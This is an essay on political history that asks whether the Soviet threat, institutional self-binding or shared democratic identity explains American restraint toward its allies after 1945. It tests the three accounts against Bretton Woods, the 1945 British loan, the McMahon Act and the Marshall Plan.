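# Whether the Soviet threat or institutional design explains American restraint toward allies after 1945

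## The two explanations and what each predicts

The Second World War left the United States more dominant than any earlier great war had left a single state. It wrecked the economies of Britain and the rest of Western Europe, and the American economy had no challenger. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote in a February 1948 memorandum that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 percent of its population. He wanted to "maintain this position of disparity" without harm to American security (quoted in G. John Ikenberry, *America Unrivaled*, 2002).

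The United States emerged from the Second World War able to dictate terms. Lisa Martin, a Harvard political scientist writing in Harvard Magazine's *Self-Binding* (2004), points out that Washington could have imposed institutions that held back other countries' economies and armies, so that no serious competitor would arise. It mostly did the reverse. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and several alliances in Asia. It bargained over the rules with governments that had little power to refuse, and many of the rules also applied to the United States.

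Political scientists say a stronger state shows restraint when it forgoes gains that it could extract from weaker partners by coercion, or accepts rules that limit its freedom to act. They disagree about what produced American restraint. The institutional explanation is that the United States deliberately bound itself through institutions to make its promises credible to weaker states, and that those institutions then kept the restraint going. The threat explanation is that the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union and could not risk exploiting them. The argument is hard to settle mainly because the institutions and the Soviet Union existed together for some forty years.

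### Institutions as a bargain between strong and weak

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, starts from the position of any state that has just won a major war and gained a windfall of power. Such a state can dominate other states, using its strength to win each dispute over the distribution of gains. It can abandon them and withdraw, or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

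The third course requires the victor to give something up now, so the victor needs a reason to choose it. Ikenberry's main reason is decline. In his account, a victor that expects others to catch up has reason to invest in favourable rules while it is strong, because the rules may still serve it once it is weaker. His other reason is the effort that coercion takes. A leader that governs by reward and punishment has to keep bargaining, monitoring and punishing, and it avoids most of that work if the others comply willingly.

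Weaker states, for their part, risk domination if they tie themselves to a much stronger state and abandonment if they rely on its protection. They might even do better to hold out, since a declining leader should offer a better deal later. Ikenberry answers that countries rebuilding after a war are in no condition to wait. Without an agreement, they lose every dispute because strength decides the outcome. An agreement gives them immediate concessions and some protection against both dangers. A trade is possible because the leader can wait for its returns and the weaker states can't. The leader gives up some immediate gains and accepts limits on its power, and in return the others willingly take part in an order that it largely designed.

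Ikenberry calls such an order "constitutional". In a constitutional democracy, the party that wins an election may not turn the army or the tax authorities on the loser, so the loser can safely accept defeat and try again. Rules among states can provide a weaker form of this protection by lowering what he calls the "returns to power", the lasting advantage a state can gain from being ahead today.

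None of this works unless weaker states believe the promise, and democracy makes it easier to believe. A large democracy makes policy slowly and in public, with rival parties and a free press scrutinizing every commitment, so its partners face fewer surprises. European and Japanese governments, firms and associations can also press their interests in Washington, though they elect nobody there. Ikenberry compares 1945 with the settlements of 1815 and 1919. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because states such as Tsar Alexander's Russia could not make binding commitments. In 1919 most of the Western powers were democracies and a bargain was within reach, but it also failed, which he blames on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, missed opportunities and quarrels among the allies. That may be right, but it leaves 1945 as the only settlement of the three that comes close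 to his model.

The last step in the institutional explanation is lock-in. Once institutions exist, people build careers, businesses and military plans around them, and leaving becomes harder each year. This leads to the explanation's boldest prediction, that American restraint should outlive the Soviet Union. Neorealists, who explain states' behavior mainly by the distribution of power among them, expected the alliances to weaken once the common enemy was gone. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argued that they had been wrong so far and would continue to be, because they had underrated both the binding effect of institutions and America's own restraint.

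Ikenberry says the investment motive disappears if the leading state expects to stay on top for the foreseeable future. This matters for later periods because, on his account, a sufficiently confident hegemon has no reason to make new institutional bargains. It would then show restraint only because old bargains are hard to leave or because restraint reduces the need for enforcement. He also grants that the United States tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as possible.

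Rules may not restrain a state that is strong enough to break them. An ally most needs the leading state's promise when that state is deciding whether to fight a major war on the ally's behalf or coerce it over something large, but that is also when the leading state gains most from breaking the promise. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions could bind a powerful state in this way. Even if the objection is right, institutions could still matter in ordinary disputes over tariffs, bases and budgets, where a state gains less from breaking a rule than it loses in reputation.

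### The Soviet Union as the reason for restraint

The threat explanation needs fewer steps. A peer rival, meaning a state strong enough to contest the leader's position worldwide, makes allies valuable. Martin writes that the Soviet challenge, first anticipated and then real, made the United States want allies that were economically strong, politically stable and adequately armed. Coercion undermines all three goals, because economic pressure leaves an ally poorer, with a smaller army and an angrier public.

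A rival also gives weaker states somewhere else to go. The neorealist Kenneth Waltz held that secondary states with a free choice join the weaker side, where they are safer and count for more. An ally can benefit from this without defecting, as long as the leader thinks it might drift into neutrality.

In his chapter of Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled*, Waltz argues that a constant Soviet threat produced a constant American policy for almost half a century. Other countries could rely on American protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security. Without that threat, he argues, policy may become "capricious", since mistakes would endanger few vital interests. The two superpowers had also constrained each other. By 1991 bipolarity, with two states far more powerful than the rest, had given way to unipolarity, with only one, and nobody constrained the superpower that remained.

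Waltz was mostly writing about whether other states would form a coalition against the United States. On American conduct toward weaker states, he remarks only that a century of interventions in Central America gives little evidence of self-restraint in the absence of countervailing power. This evidence is less clear than he suggests, because roughly half of that century fell within the Cold War, so the existence of a Soviet rival did not by itself protect weak states near the United States. A threat explanation fits those cases only if a rival's existence protects the allies whose willing help the leader needs, and perhaps only those.

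The allies' fear of the Soviet Union further complicates the threat explanation. Waltz observes that Western Europe could not make its own foreign and military policy when it was a group of six or nine states "living in fear of the Soviet Union". The Soviet army made West Germany a valuable ally, but it also left West Germany with fewer alternatives and so made it unlikely to leave the alliance, whatever the United States did.

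Martin's essay draws on both explanations. She credits the founding of the postwar institutions to American leaders who expected their preeminence to pass, but she also thinks the move from bipolarity to unipolarity explains, "at least to some extent", why the United States later turned away from those institutions. Ikenberry describes two bargains struck in the 1940s. In what he calls the realist bargain, the United States gave protection and access to its markets, and the allies gave diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the liberal bargain, the allies accepted American leadership, and the United States opened itself to their influence and played by agreed rules. He claims that the Cold War reinforced this order but did not trigger it. Waltz's reasoning implies that the liberal bargain would last only as long as the need behind the realist one.

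### Shared democracy and benign intentions

A third possible explanation is that the United States did not coerce Britain or France because it saw them as countries of its own kind. If so, both bargains look secondary. Thomas Risse develops this idea in another chapter of Ikenberry's volume, starting from Karl Deutsch's concept of a security community. This is a group of states whose people have enough sense of belonging together, and strong enough shared institutions, that they dependably expect to settle disputes without violence. Risse says that a collective identity, dense dealings across borders, and institutions with firm habits of consultation support such a community.

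His best illustration is that the United States has never treated British and French nuclear weapons as a threat, though they could do terrible damage to American cities. Material power alone can't explain this. A common enemy could explain it, at least until 1989, so the example is stronger for the years since.

A looser version of the explanation appeals to benign intentions instead of identity. Ikenberry reports that the United States was a "reluctant hegemon" in 1945 and preferred a free-trade system that would largely run itself. In a May 1947 discussion of European aid, the diplomat Charles Bohlen warned against any appearance of trying to force "the American way" on Europe. If the United States never wanted to run its allies' affairs, it did not need treaties to restrain it.

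Democracy appears in both the institutional and the identity explanations. Ikenberry argues that it makes a self-interested promise believable, while Risse argues that it changes whom Americans count as "us". The explanations differ on allies that were not democracies. If identity explains American restraint, the United States should have been rougher with these allies than with equally useful democratic ones. Risse adds that democracies draw a sharp line between themselves and outsiders, and he blames that line for some of the wars the United States fought on the periphery.

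Risse also argues that European complaints about American "arrogance and unilateralism" show the norms at work, because the allies would not complain of a broken standard if none existed. The complaints are fair evidence of what the allies expected, but little evidence of whether the United States met the standard, and Risse himself lists many cases from the 1990s where it did not.

### How to recognise restraint

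Alliances can survive for reasons unrelated to restraint. William Wohlforth, also in Ikenberry's volume, argues that the United States is so strong that other states don't find it worthwhile to combine against it. If he is right, NATO could have lasted this long even if its leader behaved badly. Testing the two explanations therefore requires looking directly at American conduct, and four signs of it are fairly easy to observe.

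The first sign of restraint is that the United States lends, buys and trades with its allies on softer terms than its strength would let it impose. The second is that it consults them before using force, which counts most when their objections change the plan. The third is that it accepts binding rules. Martin's example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, under which a tariff cut agreed between the main suppliers of a good went automatically to every other member. This is multilateralism, coordination among three or more states under agreed rules that reduce each one's freedom of action. Unilateralism is the opposite, in which a state acts alone or refuses common rules when a joint course is open to it. Many cases fall between the two, such as the Bretton Woods monetary system, in which everyone had obligations but only the dollar had a privileged place.

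The last sign is threats to withdraw troops from allies, cut off their credit, impose tariffs on them or refuse them help. Such threats are the most direct evidence of coercion but also the easiest to misread. An ally that depends on American protection knows what it could lose and may give way without being threatened. An absence of threats can therefore mean either that the United States held back or that it did not need to make any. Softer economic terms are also ambiguous, because a generous loan can carry conditions that a weaker borrower would have refused from an equal.

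### A rough calculation

The logic of the rival explanations is easier to compare in one line of arithmetic. The inequality is this reference's own illustration, and none of the writers above proposes it. The leader restrains itself when

$$v \times d + L \geq c$$

Here *v* is what an ally's willing cooperation is worth to the leader, and *d* is how much restraint raises the chance of getting it. *L* is the long-run value of locked-in rules, which the leader would damage by coercing the ally, and *c* is what coercion would yield. Suppose *c* is 20.

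| Situation | v | d | L | v × d + L | Result when c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is present | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | Restraint |
| No rival | 50 | 0.3 | 0 | 15 | Coercion |
| No rival, but valuable rules | 50 | 0.3 | 10 | 25 | Restraint |
| A rival frightens the ally into obedience | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | Coercion |

The first two rows show the threat explanation. The rival doubles the value of the ally's help, and without the rival, restraint is no longer worthwhile. In the third row the rules make up the shortfall, as Ikenberry would expect. They don't have to be worth much. With *v* at 50 and *d* at 0.3, any *L* of 5 or more is enough. But *L* is the leaders' own estimate. A government that expects to stay dominant permanently may put it near zero, and then the third row gives the same result as the second.

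The usual version of the threat explanation leaves out the case in the fourth row. The ally's help is as valuable as in the first row, but the ally is so afraid of the rival that it will cooperate almost regardless of how the leader treats it. The leader therefore gains very little from restraint and has no reason to show it. With *v* at 100 and no rules, the leader shows restraint only if *d* is at least 0.2. A rival can raise *d* by giving the ally somewhere else to turn, or lower it by making the ally desperate. Which happens depends on the ally, and a country with Soviet divisions on its border probably had less room to bargain than one farther away.

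Identity is harder to fit into this calculation. One could say that it lowers *c*, because Americans get less satisfaction from gains extracted from people they regard as their own. Risse would probably object that members of a security community mostly do not make the calculation.

The arithmetic also shows why the Cold War decades are poor evidence. With a rival present and *L* at 10, the left side is 40 with the rules and 30 without them. Both values are above the threshold, so restraint appears either way, and an outside observer could not tell whether the rules contributed anything.

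### Predictions by period

Ikenberry concedes in *After Victory* that the Cold War makes the institutional sources of order "difficult to evaluate fully", and he therefore gives special weight to the years after it. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), his look back at the book, also considers the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration. The predictions below follow from the three arguments. They are more specific than some of the theorists might like, because a prediction that allows any outcome cannot be tested.

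| Period | Institutional explanation | Threat explanation | Identity explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Restraint begins before the Cold War; the United States offers binding rules early | Hard bargaining, softening only as fear of Moscow grows | Restraint toward fellow democracies; less toward others |
| 1947–89 | Restraint, growing steadier as the rules take hold | Restraint toward allies whose willing help matters, rising and falling with the Soviet threat; coercion of allies with nowhere to go | Restraint and consultation among democracies, whatever their strategic value |
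| 1990–2008 | Restraint persists because leaving the rules is costly; fewer new commitments if leaders expect lasting primacy | Restraint weakens and policy grows erratic | Restraint persists among democracies |
| China's rise, from 2009 | Restraint persists, and the prospect of decline gives a fresh reason to invest in rules | Restraint returns as China nears the standing of a peer rival, first toward the allies most useful against it | Restraint lasts as long as both sides remain liberal democracies and see each other as such |

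The predictions in the two middle columns differ most clearly in 1945–46 and after 1990, but even there the test is weak. The Soviet Union collapsed only once, so there is a single case of a leading state losing its only peer, and several other things changed around the same time. Ikenberry reports in the introduction to his volume that the American economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, against 15 percent for the European Union and 9 percent for Japan. The allies were losing economic ground just as they lost their strategic value, and either change could make coercion more tempting. The institutions were also forty years older by then, and more states had become democracies. If restraint held up in the 1990s, the institutional and identity explanations could both account for it. If it failed in the next decade, the cause could be the missing rival, American overconfidence, the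 attacks of September 2001 or one particular president.

Timing also makes the two explanations hard to test. Institutional lock-in should weaken slowly, if it weakens at all, and defenders of the threat explanation can argue that habits take years to adjust to a new distribution of power. Waltz acknowledged that his theory predicts that a new balance will form, but not when. Risse's objection that such a claim is hard to disprove without a time limit seems right, and it applies equally to any institutionalist who answers each American breach of the rules by saying that the order as a whole still stands.

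Comparing allies at a single moment provides more cases from the same history. In any given year, America's allies differed in whether they were democracies, whether they belonged to dense institutions, and how badly the United States needed them. If the United States was more restrained toward the allies it needed more, that favours the threat explanation, even in years when every explanation predicts restraint on average. But these traits overlap, since the Western European allies were mostly democratic, deeply embedded in institutions and strategically vital.

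The months before the Cold War seem to offer the clearest test of the two explanations, but much depends on when the Soviet threat began. Martin says in one place that the Soviet Union did not become a serious threat until the 1950s, and in another that an anticipated Soviet challenge already focused American efforts after 1945. An anticipated rival can make allies more valuable, just as a present one can. American generosity in 1945 therefore supports the institutional explanation only to the extent that its planners had something other than the Soviet Union in mind.

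## 1941 to 1946: American plans and conduct before the Cold War

When American planners began work, Germany was the enemy, not the Soviet Union, and they most wanted to avoid repeating the depression of the 1930s. In August 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims that included freer trade and economic cooperation. Mazarr (2018), in *The Real History of the Liberal Order*, dates their discussions of a United Nations to the same year. The conference that designed the postwar monetary system met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944.

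Mazarr was replying to the political scientist Graham Allison, who saw the order as an unintended consequence of the Cold War. In an essay carried by Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison credits the long peace after 1945 mainly to the balance of power between the superpowers. He may be right about the peace, but the institutions predate the Cold War, so it could not have produced them.

### When the Soviet Union became the main adversary

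Stewart Patrick's 2009 book *The Best Laid Plans* traces the origins of American multilateralism. At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting of the same title, he said that Washington made an honest effort to bring the Russians into its new order until "maybe early 1946". In February 1946 Kennan sent his "long telegram" from Moscow, arguing that the Soviet leadership did not believe in lasting coexistence with the United States. In March the two governments quarrelled openly over Soviet troops in Iran.

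Other historians choose other dates, partly because they are dating different things. Some American diplomats were alarmed by Soviet conduct in Poland early in 1945. President Truman did not publicly commit the United States to resisting Soviet pressure until March 1947, when he asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey. The large military build-up came only with the Korean War in 1950. Early 1946 is probably the best date for this report, because that is roughly when American officials stopped planning for an order that included the Soviet Union.

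| Date | American action | The situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Negotiates the Bretton Woods agreements | War with Germany and Japan; the Soviet Union is an ally |
| June 1945 | Signs the UN Charter | War with Japan; the Soviet Union is still an ally |
| August 1945 | Ends Lend-Lease | Japan has surrendered; relations with Moscow are uneasy |
| December 1945 | Signs the British loan agreement | No war; relations with Moscow are uneasy |
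| May to July 1946 | Congress approves the loan | Open alarm about the Soviet Union |
| August 1946 | The McMahon Act becomes law | Open alarm about the Soviet Union |

The United States had a rival for most of the years just before the Cold War. It was fighting Germany until May 1945 and Japan until August, and a country at war needs allies too. A test of the threat explanation requires a period without a rival, and only the roughly six months from Japan's surrender to early 1946 come close. The two major institutional designs both fall outside those months.

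The threat explanation seems only partly right for 1944, although its defenders can therefore argue that Germany encouraged American restraint then as the Soviet Union did later. The war explains why Washington wanted to stay on good terms with Britain, but Britain was going to keep fighting with or without a monetary fund. The Bretton Woods rules were for the years after victory, when the United States would no longer need wartime allies.

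### What the United States signed, and how it protected itself

The Bretton Woods agreements created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that joined the Fund declared a fixed value for its currency and promised to change it only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" in its foreign payments. Once the changes added up to more than 10 percent, the Fund could object. Members also promised that, after a transition period, they would let foreigners convert the money they earned from ordinary trade and would avoid currency practices that discriminated between countries.

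These promises also bound the United States, but the penalty for breaking them mostly affected debtors. A member that devalued over the Fund's objection could lose access to the Fund's loans, which the United States was not going to need. Only the "scarce currency" clause was aimed at a country in the American position. If the whole world ran short of dollars, the Fund could declare the dollar scarce, and other members could then restrict their purchases of American goods. The clause was a concession to Britain on paper, but the Fund never used it.

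Each member of the Fund had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the sum it subscribed. The American quota was $2.75 billion out of $8.8 billion, which gave the United States about 28 percent of the votes. The United States could not carry a decision alone, but it could block any change that would dilute its share, because changing the quotas required four-fifths of the votes. The quota also capped what the Fund could draw from American taxpayers. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who negotiated for Britain, had wanted an international clearing union that might have committed the United States to about $23 billion of credit. Any member could leave the Fund at once by giving written notice.

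In the UN Charter, members promised to settle disputes peacefully, to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states, and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The United States and the four other permanent members could each veto any substantive decision, and no amendment could take effect unless all five ratified it. Article 51 preserved the right of self-defence. In August 1946 the Senate accepted the jurisdiction of the new International Court of Justice, but excluded domestic matters and let the United States decide which matters were domestic.

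Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state and one of the most committed internationalists in the government, told congressmen that the United States would not stay in the Security Council for a day without the veto. Patrick repeated the remark to the Council on Foreign Relations audience, along with Roosevelt's view that all nations should have a place to talk while the "Four Policemen" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) made the key decisions. Patrick thinks such safeguards were a lesson from Woodrow Wilson's failure to bring the United States into the League of Nations. Conservatives in Congress would accept the new institutions only if they protected American freedom of action.

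Ikenberry largely agrees that the United States gave up little. In *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003), he writes that the "actual restraints on U.S. policy were minimal", since open trade and convertible currencies suited the American economy anyway. He thinks the arrangement still reassured weaker states. Realists take the same vetoes and voting shares as evidence that the United States was never seriously bound.

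Accepting these rules was a form of restraint, but the 1944–45 agreements gave the allies much more opportunity to be heard than power to stop the United States. A better measure of restraint is how Washington acted when an ally was at its mercy, as Britain was in the autumn of 1945.

### Britain after the victory

The United States began supplying its allies through Lend-Lease in 1941 without asking for payment at the time. Britain relied on these supplies so heavily that it moved workers and factories out of export industries and into war production. By 1944 its exports had fallen to about a third of their prewar volume. Truman ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, a week after Japan agreed to surrender, and Britain had to pay for whatever was still on its way.

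The decision was abrupt, but it applied to the other recipients as well, and Congress had barred the use of Lend-Lease for postwar reconstruction that spring, so it was not simply an attempt to put pressure on Britain. Still, an administration that badly needed British goodwill would probably have looked for a slower way to end the aid. Keynes, who had warned his government of a "financial Dunkirk", had very little to bargain with when he went to Washington in September to ask for a gift or, failing that, an interest-free loan.

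In December he accepted a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, which Britain would repay in fifty annual instalments starting in 1951. The agreement added $650 million, on the same terms, for leftover Lend-Lease supplies and surplus American property. It also wrote off the rest of Britain's Lend-Lease account, more than $20 billion, and allowed Britain to skip interest in years when its foreign earnings fell too low.

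These terms were soft by commercial standards. Britain was to repay the main loan in fifty instalments of about $119 million each. Discounted at 2.5 percent, the rate on the longest American war bonds, those payments were worth roughly $3 billion in mid-1946, so about a fifth of the loan was in effect a gift. Many people in Britain resented paying any interest to an ally that had grown richer during the war, but no private lender would have offered as much.

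The loan's conditions were harsher than its price. Britain had to make sterling convertible for current trade within a year of the loan taking effect, so that countries selling goods to Britain could exchange the pounds they earned for dollars and spend them in the United States. The IMF's rules let members keep their wartime exchange controls through a transition period and required them to consult the Fund about keeping them longer only after five years. Washington had agreed to that protection in 1944, but eighteen months later it used Britain's need for cash to take most of it away.

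This is hard to reconcile with self-binding. The United States bypassed the common rules at the first good opportunity and got stricter terms through a bilateral deal. The policy also failed to achieve its aim. Britain made sterling convertible on July 15, 1947, holders of pounds rushed to exchange them for dollars, and the government suspended convertibility after five weeks, with much of the loan gone.

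American negotiators would have answered that Congress would not approve softer terms, and they were probably right. The Senate passed the loan in May 1946 by 46 votes to 34, and the House followed in July by 219 to 155. The loan would have failed in the Senate if seven supporters had changed sides. Opponents objected to Britain's unpaid debts from the First World War, its Labour government's socialism and its policy in Palestine.

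The administration at first defended the loan to Britain mainly as a way to open British and imperial markets to American exports. As relations with Moscow worsened, the loan's supporters changed their argument. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, warned that another great power would gain if the United States failed to lead. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, told members that refusing Britain would push Western Europe toward an ideology he despised. Christian Herter, a Republican congressman, told the State Department that the economic arguments were persuading his colleagues less than the thought that they might soon need Britain as a friend against Russia.

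The margins were so small that fear of the Soviet Union probably decided the vote, at least in the Senate. Nelson Rockefeller, a former assistant secretary of state, wrote in a 1951 essay that successive governments had presented each aid measure, from Lend-Lease to the British loan and even much of Bretton Woods, as necessary to avoid catastrophe. Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?* (2017) reprints part of the essay. His account suggests that Congress needed an emergency to approve aid, and in 1946 the Soviet threat was that emergency. But fear had little to do with the loan's terms, which the negotiators had fixed the previous December.

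The McMahon Act shows that fear of the Soviet Union could also make the United States less restrained toward its allies. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share the work, and in 1944 they agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. The act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, barred the government from giving atomic secrets to any foreign country, including Britain.

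By then American officials were clearly worried about the Soviet Union, so if the Soviet threat explained American restraint, we would expect them to have treated their most capable ally better. Instead, Congress tightened the bill after a Soviet spy ring came to light in Canada in February and British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May in March for passing secrets to it. A rival also makes sharing secrets more dangerous, and when the stronger state's military lead depends on a secret, the danger of sharing it can outweigh the value of the ally's help.

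The case is also a problem for the institutional explanation. *After Victory* treats American democracy as a reason to trust American promises, but here Congress cancelled a president's promise that most of its members did not know existed. Keynes had told a British colleague, in a remark Patrick quoted at the Council on Foreign Relations, that no American official could bind the United States in treaty matters, because Congress had to agree. Ikenberry's argument can still hold if it covers only commitments that Congress has debated and approved, which excludes the secret Quebec Agreement.

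### Two postwar settlements

In "The Myth of Post–Cold War Chaos" (1996), also in the Foreign Affairs collection, Ikenberry argues that the Second World War produced two settlements. One was containment, a reaction to worsening relations with Moscow that rested on nuclear deterrence and the balance of power. The other was an order among the Western democracies, a reaction to the closed economic blocs and political turmoil of the 1930s. On this account, the hard bargaining of 1945 would not make the Western order a creation of the Cold War. In his view, the end of the Cold War removed the first settlement and exposed the older one.

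He attributes four commitments to the older settlement: open trade, joint management of the world economy by governments, rules that leave room for employment and welfare policies at home, and institutions that are difficult to leave. The third offers his best evidence of restraint. In 1942 the talks were stuck because British planners wanted full employment and American planners wanted free trade. At Bretton Woods the two sides settled on a fairly open system with safeguards for domestic stability. The United States, the stronger state, had moved toward Britain on a substantive question two years before the break with Moscow. It is less clear how much the Americans gave up, since Roosevelt's own New Dealers also distrusted unregulated markets.

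The Soviet Union's place in the plans also supports Ikenberry, because governments don't usually offer a large share of the votes to a state they are organising against. Soviet delegates took part at Bretton Woods, and the Soviet quota would have been the third largest in the Fund, but Moscow chose not to join.

His account has two weaknesses. The new order was supposed to change Britain too, because Britain's system of imperial preference set lower tariffs on goods from the Empire and Commonwealth than on American goods. Ikenberry himself describes the Atlantic Charter as an American effort to commit Britain to liberal war aims. In December 1945 Parliament approved the loan and Bretton Woods together, under heavy financial pressure. Britain had helped write the rules and many of its officials believed in them, but it had limited freedom to refuse them.

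The other weakness is that Ikenberry dates the creation of the order to the "middle to late 1940s", which runs well into the Cold War. The commitments that were hardest for Washington to take back, NATO above all, came after the break with Moscow, while the institutions of 1944–45 had vetoes and were easy to leave. So the older settlement was designed before the Cold War, but much of its binding force may have come from the later one.

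### Supremacy, identity and the plans of 1940

In *Tomorrow, the World* (2020), Stephen Wertheim dates the origins of American leadership earlier and reaches a less flattering conclusion about it. Thompson, Falcone and colleagues (2022) set out and debate his argument in *Roundtable XXIII-20*. Wertheim studied the experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations brought together to plan the peace in cooperation with the State Department. After the fall of France in June 1940 left them facing a Europe under German control, they began to calculate how much of the rest of the world the United States could defend. The Soviet Union played little part in their planning, which by October had produced a memorandum calling for American "military and economic supremacy" in the non-German world.

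In 1941 the planners imagined an order that the United States and Britain would run together. According to Wertheim, they turned to a wider organization when they realised the American public would dislike a joint Anglo-American directorate. On this reading, the United Nations was a way to make American power acceptable at home, and nobody meant it to place that power under international law.

If Wertheim is right, the early dates support Ikenberry's argument much less than they seem to. They still show that the plans owed little to the Soviet Union, but planners can design an institution to serve their own country's supremacy before any rival appears. The vetoes and Hull's remark fit this reading well. The scarce-currency clause and the concessions on employment fit it less well, since the planners did not need either to win over American voters.

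Several reviewers doubt that a few study groups had so much influence. William Hitchcock asks for evidence that the Council on Foreign Relations mattered, given how little the book covers Roosevelt and the officials who ran the war. Michael Falcone points out that the United States closed more than half of its military installations between 1946 and 1949 and expected Britain to keep maintaining order in the eastern Mediterranean. He and others argue that only the Cold War turned an ambition into lasting commitments. Wertheim partly concedes this but notes that demobilization was never complete and that planning documents already named "preponderant power" as a goal in 1947.

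Patrick's explanation is the most favourable to the Americans. He argues in *The Best Laid Plans* that the United States chose multilateralism, and kept to it after 1947, mainly because of a lasting national identity and new ideas drawn from the disasters of the 1930s and the war, rather than the distribution of power or crude material interest. He tests this with a thought experiment, telling a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the postwar world would have had far fewer institutions and rules if Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union or even imperial Britain had emerged from the war as the dominant power.

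This argument is persuasive about Germany and the Soviet Union, and it explains why the United States wanted rules at all, which a purely material account can't. It does less to explain the treatment of Britain, a fellow democracy with much the same liberal traditions. Patrick allows for some hypocrisy. American support for ending the colonial empires, for example, was sincere, but it also promised new markets for American companies and perhaps new bases.

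### What the timing separates

The chronology supports different conclusions about institutions and about generosity. The main rules were in place before Washington saw the Soviet Union as its chief adversary, and those who wrote them had invited the Soviet Union to join. The strong version of the threat explanation, that the Soviet danger created the postwar institutions, is therefore wrong. The United States also kept making rules during the six months when it had no clear enemy. In December 1945, the month of the British loan, it published proposals for a world trade organization and invited other governments to negotiate lower tariffs.

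The Soviet threat explains American generosity better than institutional design does. In those same six months the United States cut off supplies to Britain, its closest ally, and used Britain's shortage of money to extract an early opening of the sterling area. Congress approved even this bargain only after members had begun to worry about Russia. But the United States wrote off most of the Lend-Lease account before this worry began, and from 1943 it paid almost three-quarters of the cost of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which fed people in Poland and Yugoslavia as well as Italy and Greece. Relief for the hungry did not require a Soviet threat, but long-term money for an ally's recovery seems to have been much harder to get without one.

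## 1947 to 1955: What the Soviet threat changed

In 1945 Britain had to borrow from the United States at interest and promise to make sterling convertible within a year. From 1948 it received about $3.2 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as a gift, and kept its currency controls. Britain was no stronger the second time, so its bargaining power can't explain the better terms. But by 1948 officials in Washington regarded the Soviet Union as an adversary, and they had learned that Western Europe's economy was in much worse shape than they had assumed in 1945.

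### Aid on new terms

By the spring of 1947 Western Europe was running out of dollars to pay for American food, coal and machinery. George Marshall, the secretary of state, offered help in a speech at Harvard on June 5 and asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme. Congress approved the aid in April 1948. By the end of 1951 the United States had provided roughly $13 billion, a little over 1 percent of its output in those years. About nine-tenths of the aid came as grants, a far larger share than the gift element in the British loan.

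Recipient governments mostly got goods rather than cash. They sold the goods to their own firms and households and put the proceeds into a "counterpart" fund in their own currency. They could spend 95 percent of it at home if American officials agreed. Britain used most of its fund to reduce public debt, while France put most of its into investment, so the American veto seems to have left governments a good deal of choice.

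The recipients also helped divide the aid. Will Clayton, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, had written in May 1947 that "the United States must run this show," but Washington asked the recipients' new body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), to propose the shares. Four officials, from Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, drafted the first division in the summer of 1948, and their governments argued over it into the autumn. The United States kept the final decision, but a leader that wanted to play its clients off against each other would have divided the money itself.

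Officials gave several reasons for the Marshall Plan. Kennan's planning staff wrote in May 1947 that it blamed Europe's troubles largely on the war and did not see communist activity as their root. It added that further communist successes would endanger American security. Clayton stressed the loss of markets for American exports. Marshall said at Harvard that the policy was "directed not against any country or doctrine" and left the offer open to the Soviet Union, which turned it down.

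In December 1947 Truman asked Congress for $17 billion over four years for the Marshall Plan. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in March Truman told Congress that the Soviet Union was destroying the independence of other European nations and urged it to pass the plan quickly. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74, far wider margins than the British loan had received. Europe's dollar shortage would probably have led to some American aid without a Soviet threat, but it is hard to see Congress giving away so much.

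Washington could also withhold the aid to put pressure on allies. In March 1948 Marshall publicly warned Italians that it would stop if they voted the communists into power. In December, after Dutch troops attacked the Indonesian republic, the United States suspended aid meant for the Dutch East Indies, and some senators wanted to cut off the Netherlands too. American officials feared that a colonial war would push Indonesian nationalists toward Moscow. In both cases, fear of communism gave the United States a reason to coerce an ally as well as to aid it.

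Britain came under similar pressure over the atomic bomb. The 1943 Quebec Agreement required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb. When Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper learned of this in 1947, they wanted Britain to give up its right of consent before they voted on Marshall aid, and Britain did so in January 1948.

### Discrimination against American goods

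Under the 1945 loan agreement, Britain promised not to discriminate against American exports. The United States stopped insisting on this after sterling convertibility failed in the summer of 1947, and it soon helped finance discrimination. OEEC members agreed to remove quotas on trade with one another while keeping them on goods that cost dollars. In 1950 they set up the European Payments Union with $350 million of American money. Each month the Union combined a country's surpluses and deficits with all the other members into a single balance, which the country settled partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit. France could therefore buy Belgian steel partly on credit, but had to pay for American steel entirely in dollars.

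The US Treasury feared that Western Europe would become a permanent closed trading bloc. The Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, prevailed by arguing that Europe could not yet earn the dollars to pay for unrestricted imports, and that a larger European market would make European industry productive enough to do without aid. Paul Hoffman, the agency's head, told the OEEC in October 1949 to build a single large market. Congress had already written support for European unification into the aid law that spring. The Soviet threat made a strong Europe more urgent, but Americans also favored a single European market because they believed a continental market had made their own country rich.

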